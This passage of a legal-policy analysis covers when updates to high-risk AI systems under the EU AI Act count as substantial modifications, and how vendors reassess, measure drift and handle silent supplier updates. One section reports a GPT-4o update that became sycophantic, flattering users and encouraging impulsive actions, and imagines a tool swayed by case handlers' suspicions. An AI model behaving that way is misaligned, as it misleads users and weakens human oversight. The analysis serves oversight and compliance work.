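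A vendor shouldn't be able to keep updates from counting as substantial modifications just by declaring a broad range of changes in advance, because a change counts as foreseen only if the vendor's assessment covers it. The proviso that the system must continue to meet the requirements merely repeats what the law demands of every high-risk system. A vendor that wants a broad declaration has to produce equally broad evidence, so it does much of the work before release. CERRE adds that changes to systems that continue to learn must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because changes beyond those limits could create new risks. The same limit makes sense for a planned retraining or model replacement.

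A vendor can also widen a declaration more subtly, by setting a low pass mark. A mark of 80% leaves room for almost any update, but the vendor must then show that 80% would have been appropriate at release, and describe the planned changes and the resulting performance to every agency that buys the tool. Many agencies would ask why the vendor of a tool with 91% accuracy wants permission to let it fall to 80%.

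These replies are legally sound, but they assume that somebody reads the declaration critically. FDA staff do that before a device reaches patients. Under the AI Act, the most likely outside reader before release is the agency, and a small one may not be able to tell a demanding test from an easy one. A market surveillance authority can reject a weak declaration, but it may not look until claimants have complained. Some vendors will probably get away with declarations that are too broad.

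A strict approach also has a drawback. If authorities accepted declarations only for trivial changes, vendors would have little reason to write them. They would judge each update after seeing its results, with a commercial interest in finding that nothing important had changed. A declaration commits the vendor to a pass mark before it knows whether the next version will meet it. A demanding declaration may therefore protect claimants better than case-by-case judgement, even though it leads to fewer formal reassessments.

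The worry is more serious for a long series of covered changes, because the changes could add up. The specimen limits this by using the assessed version as a fixed baseline and by expiring after two years. The Commission could require both in its guidelines. That would place little burden on vendors and achieve much of what CERRE wants from a periodic check on accumulated updates.

A declared change can also be sound for the vendor's own tool and still cause harm elsewhere, as with the ward alarms in CERRE's hospital example. If another department's software uses the benefits tool's score, the vendor should list that software in its declaration and warn the software's operator before the score changes. The Act does not clearly require the vendor to test the other department's software, and the vendor may not know about that software unless the agency discloses it.

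## The new conformity assessment and what it involves

The cheaper language model that the benefits vendor found in June falls outside the vendor's declaration, and switching to it will almost certainly be a substantial modification. The first sentence of Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the vendor sells the modified tool to nobody else and the same agency keeps using it. If the rule didn't cover continued use by the same agency, the vendor could argue that the agency already has the tool and that an update puts nothing new on the market.

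The vendor should finish the assessment before the new model handles its first live claim. The sentence sets no deadline, but the European Commission's text of Recital 128 treats the modified tool as a new AI system, and a provider has to assess a new system before releasing it. Until the assessment is finished, the agency can keep using the version the vendor has already assessed.

Timing is a bigger problem if the vendor realises that an update was substantial only after releasing it. The agency is then using a version that nobody has assessed, and the safest course is to restore the old version while the vendor assesses the new one.

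### When the provider assesses itself

Providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include benefits, policing, asylum and justice, follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The annex is only a few sentences long. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, explains it in a non-binding guide. The provider makes three checks:

1. **The quality management system.** The provider verifies that its system for managing quality meets Article 17, which lists 13 elements. This check should be quick after a model replacement, because most of the system concerns the company and not the individual tool. The vendor still has to confirm that its procedures cover the new supplier.
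2. **The technical documentation.** The provider examines the documentation to assess whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements. AESIA recommends collecting all the documents, confirming that they cover each requirement, assessing the tool against each one and recording how. Some requirements need only a review of documents, while others need tests. Most of the work on a new model is in this step.
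3. **The process.** The provider verifies that the design and development of the tool, and its post-market monitoring, match the documentation. AESIA wants qualified staff who know the system to do this. For the benefits tool, they might check that the engineers really ran the tests described in the file, and that the monitoring plan looks for the new model's typical mistakes.

The tool passes once the provider has completed these checks successfully. Nobody outside the company approves the result, but AESIA stresses that the provider must document the whole procedure and keep that documentation available for the market surveillance authority. Annex VI does not require the people who check the tool to be different from those who changed it, but a careful vendor would separate the two because engineers who chose a model are poorly placed to judge it.

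*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Omnibus, allows small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" to use a simplified technical documentation form, which the Commission has to produce. SMEs without partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management system. Neither rule lowers the standard the tool has to meet.

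### When a notified body assesses the system

A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Among Annex III systems, only the biometric systems in point 1 may need to be assessed by one. Point 1 covers remote biometric identification (such as face recognition in a crowd), sorting people by biometric traits, and emotion recognition.

The provider of a high-risk biometric system can choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. If neither exists, or if it has applied a standard only in part, it must use a notified body. By October 2026, the only harmonised standard to appear was on quality management, and it does not cover the high-risk requirements. If that is still true when the rules start to apply, every provider of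 these systems will need a notified body.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the procedure:

1. The provider applies to one notified body and submits its technical documentation and the documents on its quality management system.
2. The body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17, and gives reasons.
3. The body examines the technical documentation. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it.
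4. If all other reasonable ways of verifying compliance have proved insufficient, the body can also demand access to the model, including its parameters.
5. If the system complies, the body issues a certificate. If it does not, the body refuses and explains why. Where the training data caused the failure, the provider has to retrain the system before it applies again.

The body then audits the provider periodically and may test certified systems again. VDE, a German technology association, describes a forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, that should make these assessments more consistent. According to VDE, the standard covers the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence for each requirement.

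The provider can normally choose its notified body. But if law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities will put the system into service, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, and under Article 74(8) that will often be the data protection authority. For EU institutions, AESIA identifies the European Data Protection Supervisor as the notified body. The lack of choice stops a vendor of police face recognition from looking for a lenient assessor. However, if the system later causes harm, the authority investigating it may be the one that approved it.

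An outside assessment can take a long time. AESIA reports that medical devices in Spain have taken roughly 6 to 12 months from application to approval, and recently up to 18. Assessments of AI systems may be faster or slower, but no notified body existed under the AI Act when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. If each new model required an 18-month wait, a biometric vendor would often be selling a system based on an outdated model.

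AI systems in regulated products follow the procedure in the relevant product law, plus some parts of Annex VII. Those parts do not include point 4.7, the annex's rule on changes, so the product law determines which changes the manufacturer has to report.

### Changes to a certified system

Point 4.7 applies to any change that "could affect" a certified system's compliance or its intended purpose. The provider must tell the notified body when it plans such a change or learns that one has occurred. The body then decides whether the change requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4) or only a supplement to the existing certificate. If only a supplement is needed, the body issues it once it approves the change.

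Point 4.7 helps to reconcile "is affected" in Article 3(23) with "may affect" in Recital 128. It uses nearly the same words as the recital but attaches a milder consequence. The notified body examines any change that could affect compliance, and only some of those changes need a new assessment. If every such change were a substantial modification, the notified body would not have to decide which ones need a new assessment.

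The more natural reading of point 4.7 is that some unforeseen changes also need only a supplement. The point does not mention foreseen changes, and it requires the body to make a decision about the change itself. Supplements could instead be only for changes that the provider foresaw, which are never substantial modifications. The body's choice would then still have some purpose even if the recital applied literally to all other changes.

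Point 4.7 has no exception for pre-determined changes either. Read literally, it requires a provider that retrains its system under a declared plan to tell the notified body whenever the retraining could affect compliance. The body could not demand a new conformity assessment, because the change is not a substantial modification, but it could require a supplement to the certificate. It seems more sensible to treat a change within the plan as already approved, since the body examined the plan before it issued the certificate. A provider can avoid the doubt by asking the body to address planned changes in the certificate, which may contain conditions.

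### What this implies for self-assessment

Annex VI has no equivalent of point 4.7. The benefits vendor has no certificate to supplement and no notified body to ask. One might conclude that the vendor has no middle option and must follow the full procedure for every change that could affect compliance.

That result would be strange because the definition of substantial modification is the same for both procedures. A change that needs only a supplement for a face recognition system should not need a new assessment for another tool just because the vendor assesses that tool itself. That result would also be stricter for the benefits tool than for a biometric system, even though the legislators considered biometric systems sensitive enough to need outside assessment in some cases.

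The better conclusion is that a self-assessing vendor has to do the notified body's job itself. Before it releases an update that could affect compliance, it should examine the update and decide in writing whether a new assessment is necessary. If not, it should add a dated supplement to the technical documentation. The earlier proposal to check every unforeseen update, and reassess the tool only if a real doubt remains, works the same way. Point 4.7 does not bind self-assessing vendors, but it shows that the proposal fits the Act's design.

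Self-assessment lacks an independent decision-maker. The Commission could address this through Article 43(6), which allows it to extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to the other Annex III uses. The article requires it to consider how well internal control prevents risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The second consideration makes an early extension unlikely.

### What the vendor can reuse

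A substantial modification requires a full new conformity assessment, but not necessarily all new evidence. CERRE cites the Blue Guide's rule on reusing tests and documents that a modification does not affect. The AI Act does not contain this rule, but Annex VI does not prevent a provider from relying on earlier tests that remain valid.

The switch to the cheaper model might divide the file as follows:

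| Requirement | What the vendor can keep | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risks from parts that stay the same, such as file storage | Risks from the new model and its supplier |
| Data (Article 10) | Checks on the claims used to train the scoring component | A check that this component still works with the new model's output |
| Logging (Article 12) | Tests of how the tool stores its logs | A test that the logs record the new model's operation |
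| Transparency (Article 13) | Instructions for unchanged screens | Declared accuracy and known limits |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The design of the review screen | The exercise in which case handlers look for deliberate errors |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | The fixed set of past claims and the login tests | Results on those claims, results by group, and tests of attacks on the model |

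The vendor can also use the tests it ran on the model in June, provided the model and the rest of the tool have not changed since. For a smaller modification, such as a loosened filter, much more of the old evidence would remain valid.

### What the vendor has to renew

The technical documentation must describe the new version. Annex IV also requires a description of relevant changes over the system's lifetime, so the vendor should add to the file's history instead of overwriting it. An authority may also need to know later which version recommended refusing a particular claim.

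The provider states in the EU declaration of conformity that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The old declaration covers the old version, so the vendor needs to sign a new one. AESIA notes that a provider must keep the declaration for 10 years after the system's release. If the modified tool is a new system, a new 10-year period presumably begins.

The CE marking looks the same after a new assessment, so the agency cannot tell from the marking on a self-assessed tool whether the vendor has reassessed it. For software, the marking can be digital, and users reach it through the interface. If a notified body was involved, its identification number follows the marking.

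The vendor also has to register the system in the EU database under Article 49. The Act does not specify whether a substantially modified system needs a new entry or an update to the old one. Either way, the vendor has to keep the information current, including a copy of the declaration of conformity. For systems in the public part of the database, a new declaration may be the easiest sign of a reassessment for an outsider to find. Entries for law enforcement, migration and asylum systems are in a non-public section.

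### What an assessment costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for the "incremental" cost of complying with the Act. "Incremental" suggests costs beyond what a company would spend anyway, and the estimate covers only some high-risk systems. It is unclear from the wording whether the range includes the conformity assessment, a notified body's fees or the quality management system. The range is therefore a rough guide to compliance costs, not a reliable estimate of the price of one reassessment.

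People have disagreed about whether to count the cost of the quality management system since the Act was a proposal. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included it in a cost estimate and said that setting one up costs hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff had left it out of their impact assessment because most companies that make AI systems already had one. This dispute matters much less for a substantial modification, because by then the vendor has built its quality management system and most of the extra cost is for testing the new version and updating the file.

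Notified bodies charge for their time. BSI, a certification company, was still seeking designation when it published its price list, *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025). Its standard rate for assessing technical documentation is €4,356 a day, with a three-day minimum of €13,068. Assessing the quality management system costs €2,390 a day, and reissuing a certificate costs €1,088 for up to two hours of work. The list has no separate price for a supplement, but one that needed little review could cost far less than a new assessment. Micro, small and medium-sized companies get discounts of 20%, 15% and 10%, respectively.

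The benefits vendor pays no such fees because it assesses itself. Its main costs are staff time, independent reviewers for the test claims, and use of the new model during tests.

### Duties for updates below the threshold

An update that is not a substantial modification does not need a new conformity assessment, but the provider's other duties continue:

- **Documentation.** Article 11 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation up to date. If an update changes the tool's accuracy or limits, the instructions for the agency need to change too.
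- **Managing modifications.** Under Article 17(1)(a), the quality management system must include procedures for managing modifications. AESIA covers these procedures together with conformity assessment in its guide to quality management, which makes sense because a vendor needs a process for deciding which updates to reassess.
- **Logging.** Under Article 12(2)(a), the tool must be able to record events that help to identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. The Act does not list what to record. For the benefits tool, the logs should at least connect each recommendation to the versions of the model, system prompt and filters that produced it.
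- **Monitoring after release.** Under Article 72, the provider has to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, following a written plan. As amended by the European Parliament and Council, the article requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027. Providers will not have to use the template.
- **Corrective action.** If the provider has reason to think that the system does not comply, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, as appropriate, and to inform the deployers concerned.

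These duties also help when a vendor has wrongly treated an update as ordinary. Suppose a new system prompt passes the vendor's tests, but after a month the monitoring data show that the tool recommends refusing many more claims from carers. The vendor has to correct the tool whether or not the update was a substantial modification. It also needs to reconsider its decision to treat the update as ordinary, because there is now reason to doubt that the tool complies.

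### Fines for providers

Failing to meet the duties for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The limit is the higher figure for large companies. For SMEs it is the lower one, as the wiki State of AI explains, and the Omnibus extended this to small mid-caps. For a vendor with a turnover of €50 million, the limit is therefore €1.5 million if it is an SME or small mid-cap and €15 million otherwise. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can lead to fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

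Article 99(4), which sets the middle tier of fines, refers to the provider's duties in Article 16 but not to Article 43(4). Those duties include putting the system through the right conformity assessment before release. Under Recital 128, the modified tool counts as a new system, so a vendor that skipped the reassessment released that system without the required assessment. The vendor could still argue that it released its tool years earlier, after a proper assessment. Even if a court accepted that argument, Article 99(1) requires member states to have penalties for any infringement of the Act.

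The Omnibus also added breaches of the cooperation duties in Article 25 to this tier. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies that are providers.

### Who enforces the rules

National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems, including the benefits tool, whose vendor uses another company's model. The AI Office has exclusive competence if the same provider, or companies in the same undertaking, developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Article 75(1) has four exceptions, where national authorities remain responsible:

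- AI systems related to products under Annex I;
- systems for critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2);
- systems that law enforcement or border authorities provide, and certain systems from financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice (Annex III, point 8).

The exception for law enforcement depends on who provides the system. If a police force builds its own tool, a national authority supervises it. But if a model supplier sells the police a tool based on its own model, the AI Office appears to be responsible for the supplier. The national authority still supervises the police as the deployer, because the AI Office's competence extends to deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking. (The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms and search engines.)

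An update can therefore change who supervises a tool. If a model supplier sells its own benefits tool and then switches it to a competitor's model, the tool no longer meets the condition for supervision by the AI Office, and a national authority takes over. If a model supplier buys the benefits vendor and the tool runs on the supplier's model, supervision moves from the national authority to the AI Office. The Act does not seem to contain a procedure for handing over the file in either case.

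In a dispute about an update, the AI Office can order a provider to give it access to a system, explain it and retain relevant data, which would help if the provider was about to delete the old version. The Office can fine a provider for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, including those that Article 99(4) does not list, so the argument about Article 43(4) would not help a provider under its supervision. If a provider ignores an order to correct its system, the Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the provider's average daily income or turnover.

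A national authority that suspects an infringement by such a provider can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months. If the Office decides not to open a case, it must give reasons. Its power to impose fines expires after five years. For a continuing infringement, that period starts only when the infringement ends, so a provider that keeps running an unassessed version probably could not escape a fine by waiting.

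## Measuring what an update changed

Whether an unforeseen update affects compliance depends on how it changes the tool's behaviour, so the vendor has to measure the change. Researchers have compared successive versions of commercial language models on many tasks, though seldom on benefit claims or court cases. They often find that a new version is better on average but worse for particular cases or groups, so the vendor can't rely solely on a supplier's assurance that its new model is an improvement.

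### The 2023 study of GPT-4

In an early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

This result exaggerates what the model lost. Half of the numbers were prime, so a model that always answers "not prime" scores 50%. The June version gave that answer for about 99% of the numbers, so it would have scored almost 100% on a test without any primes. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. These changes in behavior don't prove that it had become worse at arithmetic. The study also doesn't show that OpenAI changed a model in secret, because, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out, the two versions were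 explicitly different releases.

The difference between habit and skill matters little to a claimant. A tool that starts to recommend refusal by default does harm even if it could assess the claim correctly under a different prompt. The vendor also has to count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately, because a tool that approves everyone will appear very accurate if nearly all the test claims come from eligible people.

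### Better on average, worse in some cases

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compares three versions of GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3 on how well they meet individual requirements, such as mentioning customer support. In most cases an update changed the result by less than 1% or improved it, but in 22.9% of cases the newer version did worse. Declines of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not state as for those it did. The benefits tool may have mentioned the right to appeal only because the old model did so without being instructed to. If the vendor's system prompt doesn't require it, the next model may leave it out.

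It is hard to predict which answers an update will make worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers five updates and six benchmarks and finds no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, that identifies the affected cases across all tasks. So the vendor can't recheck only the claims the new model is unsure about.

Rolling back an update can also make some results worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judged whether search results were relevant. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of earlier capability, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. A vendor that rolls back an update to protect one group of claimants should check whom the rollback harms.

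A simple first measurement is the share of cases where the two versions reach different outcomes. *RADE* (2026) recommends this for outcomes such as answering, declining or escalating to a person. For the benefits tool, the vendor would count the claims whose recommendation changed. The vendor can then inspect those claims, but the count doesn't capture changes in the reasons behind an unchanged recommendation, which the vendor has to check separately.

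### Strictness, old law and refusals

Essay marking, like benefit decisions, can be a high-risk use under Annex III, and in both a model can be too strict or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a preregistered audit of five model version changes. All five changed how strictly the model marked. Agreement with human scores rose after two, fell after two and showed no clear change after one. These results refuted the researchers' prediction that strictness would shift while agreement stayed about the same.

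*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests models on cases under the old and new versions of statutes. All nine model configurations in the main test scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models still did worse on old-law cases. An agency often has to decide a claim under the rules that applied when the person lost their job, even if parliament has since changed those rules. If the vendor's test set contains few such claims, the vendor may not notice that the tool gets most of them wrong.

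Models also differ in what they refuse to process. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that models refused an average of 1.2% to 3.9% of requests to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues, depending on the model. The rates might differ for official files. But asylum files often describe torture or sexual violence, so an immigration office that switches models should check whether the new model refuses them more often than the old one.

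### How bias moves between versions

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of bias over time. Models from five suppliers decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each run of a model on a pitch took 5,400 calls. Facchini repeated the audit three times between September 2025 and October 2026, for 248,400 calls in total.

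On the main pitch, every model gave more money to founders from elite universities in every run. But an update could change the form of the advantage. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among the founders who got money, the elite advantage shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at these amounts would have concluded that the bias had fallen. Similarly, a benefits vendor that checks only how much money the tool recommends could miss a change in who gets any.

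Studies of successive GPT models also find no steady improvement:

- In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), most kinds of bias fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.
- In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), explicit bias fell from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, while implicit bias persisted or even grew.
- In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026), one measure of the gap between text about women and text about men changed direction between GPT-3 and GPT-4, then changed back in GPT-5.

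Switching to another supplier can make a bigger difference. Among the eleven models covered in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), the most biased showed 8.1 times as much bias as the least biased. The models also differed in whether religion, gender or race affected their outputs most, so two models with the same overall score could be unfair to different groups.

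None of these studies measures bias in a benefits tool, and a vendor's prompt and filters may reduce or increase a model's bias. The studies give the vendor a reason to test each new model for bias, but they can't replace that test.

### The same name, a year later

Facchini could also test one model, GPT-4.1, a year apart under the same identifier, using character-for-character identical prompts. The overall pattern of bias had changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). The elite advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for founders with French names disappeared. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, there was no further detectable change.

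The evidence is stronger for the overall change than for any one part of it. No single effect remained significant under the stricter analysis, which accounts for the small number of founder names. Facchini also can't tell whether OpenAI replaced the model or only changed how it runs, and the 2025 records don't show which model answered.

Other evidence makes such changes plausible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Faults in the infrastructure that runs a model can have similar effects. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded its Claude models' responses in August and early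 September 2025.

A model's answers also vary without any update. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models on 500 questions based on real cases, using the setting that should make answers most repeatable. When the identical question was repeated, the answer sometimes favored the other party. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that in Chen and colleagues' 2023 study, a single version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. A benefits vendor should therefore run the old version twice on the same claims. If 4% of the recommendations change between those two runs, a 5% difference between the old and new versions is weak evidence that the update had any effect.

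### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

An update can pass its developer's tests and still change behaviour in a way that matters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. After OpenAI finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025, the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

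The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

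A similar change could pass unnoticed in the benefits tool. Suppose case handlers can type comments on a claim, and a new model's output is more easily swayed by the suspicions they express. If the vendor's test claims contain no comments, the tool's accuracy will look unchanged. But the case handlers would lose an independent second opinion, which bears on human oversight under Article 14. The vendor should let experienced case handlers try a new version freely before release, and should design another test if they complain, even vaguely.

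### Detecting a change from outside

A vendor that reaches a model over the internet can't inspect it, but it can test whether the answers still come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical comparison of two samples:

1. The user collects answers to a fixed set of prompts from a reference, such as the published model or the same service at an earlier date.
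2. The user collects answers to the same prompts from the service today.
3. The test compares the answers character by character. If answers from different samples differ more than answers within one sample do, by more than chance would explain, the test concludes that the two sources are not the same.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression or hidden watermarks. The researchers then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. Eleven of the services gave answers that did not match those of Meta's published models.

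Later methods are cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the first piece of its reply. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 services. This is consistent with Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, because most of the year Facchini studied came after the monitoring ended in 2025. The method works only on services that return these probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, 23% of the services they could reach did so.

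Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that restriction in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). They look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two words to begin its reply, because even a tiny change in the model then shifts the odds noticeably. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes at 8. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents a year per service.

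These methods detect that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. They can react to a single step of extra training that alters no recommendation. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of a detected difference and the difference in accuracy on programming tasks (R² = 0.39). A negative result is not conclusive either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the equality test to resold model access, warns that passing it does not certify that a service supplies the promised model, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. The benefits vendor can use these methods as an alarm, but when it goes off, the vendor still has to run the tool on real claims.

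### How many claims the vendor has to test

Suppose the benefits vendor declares an accuracy of 92% and its pass mark is 90%. It wants to know whether an update has pushed accuracy down to 90%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The usual formula for the number of test claims is:

n = [ (a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁) ]²

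Here p₀ is the declared accuracy (0.92) and p₁ the lower one (0.90). The values a = 1.645 and b = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The two square roots are 0.2713 and 0.3, so:

n = [ (1.645 × 0.2713 + 0.842 × 0.3) ÷ 0.02 ]² = (34.94)² ≈ 1,220

The vendor should expect about 98 errors in 1,220 claims if accuracy is still 92%, and 122 if it has fallen to 90%. The test signals a drop in accuracy at about 114 errors.

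Someone has to determine the correct decision for each of these claims, which takes about 400 hours at 20 minutes a claim. The vendor can reduce this work by running both versions on the same claims, because then only the claims that exactly one version gets right affect the comparison. If the new version introduces errors on 3% of the claims and corrects errors on 1%, accuracy falls by the same two points, but about 620 claims are enough to detect the drop.

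Suppose self-employed people make up a tenth of claimants, and the vendor wants to run the same check on their claims, with the same two accuracy levels. It needs 1,220 claims from self-employed people, which means drawing about 12,200 claims if it samples at random. A random sample of 1,220 would include only about 122 of their claims, giving the vendor roughly a one in five chance of detecting the fall in accuracy.

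The overall average can hide a drop in accuracy for self-employed people, because they are only a tenth of claimants. If accuracy falls from 92% to 83% for them and rises from 92% to 93% for everyone else, the average is still 0.1 × 83% + 0.9 × 93% = 92%. The declared figure remains correct even though the tool now makes more than twice as many mistakes about self-employed people.

The vendor can avoid most of the extra work by sampling self-employed claimants directly instead of relying on a random sample of all claimants. Large declines also take far fewer claims to detect. About 205 claims from the group are enough to detect a fall from 88% to 82%. But some groups, such as people who have worked in several countries, may be so small that only a large decline is detectable. Running separate 5% tests for five groups also raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 23%, if the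 tests are independent. The vendor can use a stricter limit for each group, which requires more claims, or use new claims to repeat any test that raises an alarm.

The calculation also assumes that nothing has changed, which favours the vendor. A vendor that tests 100 claims will probably find no significant decline, but only because the test is too small. To demonstrate that accuracy is still above 90%, the vendor should instead assume that it has fallen to 90% and check whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. If the true accuracy is 92%, this takes about 1,300 claims, and the tool has to get at least 91.4% of them right. This test suits a conformity assessment better because the provider has to demonstrate compliance.

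### From a measured shift to a legal conclusion

A measured shift in a model's behavior is evidence that an update affected compliance, but it doesn't settle whether the update is a substantial modification. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which extra training cut how often a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. The paper treats this as relevant evidence under Article 3(23), but notes that the article sets no numerical threshold and that whether a new assessment is needed is a legal question. The examples of substantial modifications in *Update Opacity* (2026) include unplanned updates that cause "materially different" accuracy or robustness, but someone still has to decide which differences are material.

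Statistical significance can't determine whether an update is a substantial modification, because it depends partly on the number of claims tested. With about 115,000 labelled claims, the vendor could reliably detect a fall from 92% to 91.8%, which alone would hardly be a reason to doubt the tool's compliance. With 100 claims, the vendor could miss a fall large enough to raise that doubt.

An accuracy test also can't settle whether 90% is an appropriate level under Article 15, whether the logs are complete, or whether the vendor foresaw the update.

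## Silent updates by the model supplier

A vendor's tests can show that the model behind its tool has changed even though the vendor has done nothing. Suppose the benefits tool calls the supplier's model by a general name, and the supplier assigns that name to a newer model without telling anyone. The tool would then use a model the vendor has never assessed to recommend who should get unemployment benefit.

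The Act has no provision for silent updates by a model supplier. CERRE's closest example is a hiring-tool vendor that switches models itself, and the Commission has not yet published its guidelines, so the answer has to come from Article 3(23). The most plausible reading is that a supplier's silent replacement of the model is usually a substantial modification, and that the vendor has to deal with it.

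### Does the supplier's update modify the tool?

Four premises lead to the conclusion that it does:

1. The model is a component of the tool, so a change to the model is a change to the tool.
2. Article 3(23) covers a change regardless of who makes it.
3. The vendor's initial assessment did not foresee the change.
4. The change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements.

A vendor could dispute premise 1 by arguing that the model is an outside service. The tool sends text to the supplier and gets text back, as it might when querying a population register, and the vendor's code makes the same call after the update as before. But the Act's preamble treats models as essential components of AI systems, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* page refers to components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". The vendor wrote its system prompt for this model, set its thresholds using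 the model's output and assessed the model together with the rest of the system. The model also produces the assessment that the agency is paying for, whereas a register only supplies facts about a claimant.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion to CERRE's paper on modifications, describes how an AI agent may call a search engine while running. The search company may not know that it is serving a high-risk system. It is much harder to say that a provider "incorporated" a service like that.

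The supplier might also change how the model runs without changing the model itself, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely or adding a safety filter. This should count as a change to the tool, because someone has altered a component and it now behaves differently. By contrast, a recession that brings the agency unusual claimants leaves the tool the same. Even an accidental fault in the supplier's machines can be a change, since the definition does not mention intent.

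Premise 2 is the easiest to defend. Article 3(23) does not specify who makes the change, and Article 25(1)(b) expressly covers substantial modifications by third parties. For certified biometric systems, Annex VII requires the provider to report both changes it plans and changes it learns have occurred. The requirement to report changes it learns of would have little use if only the provider's own changes counted.

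Whether the initial assessment foresaw the change depends on what the vendor wrote in its file. "The supplier may update the model from time to time" is too vague to help. A more careful vendor might state that it runs a fixed set of claims through the tool every night, and that the tool stops if accuracy or any group's approval rate leaves a stated range. Article 43(4) allows something similar for tools that continue to learn, which can also change before anyone has checked the result.

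The analogy is limited, because the provider of a learning tool has designed and assessed the learning process, while the benefits vendor doesn't know what its supplier will change or why. The vendor can't test a new model before release or promise to restore the old one. A declaration based on nightly tests could plausibly cover small changes in how the supplier runs the same model. It should not cover a new model unless the supplier has agreed to give notice and keep the old version available, in which case the update is no longer silent.

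Premise 4 does not hold for every silent change. If the supplier fixes a fault that occasionally delayed answers, the vendor has no real reason to doubt the tool's compliance, but a new model nearly always provides one.

 
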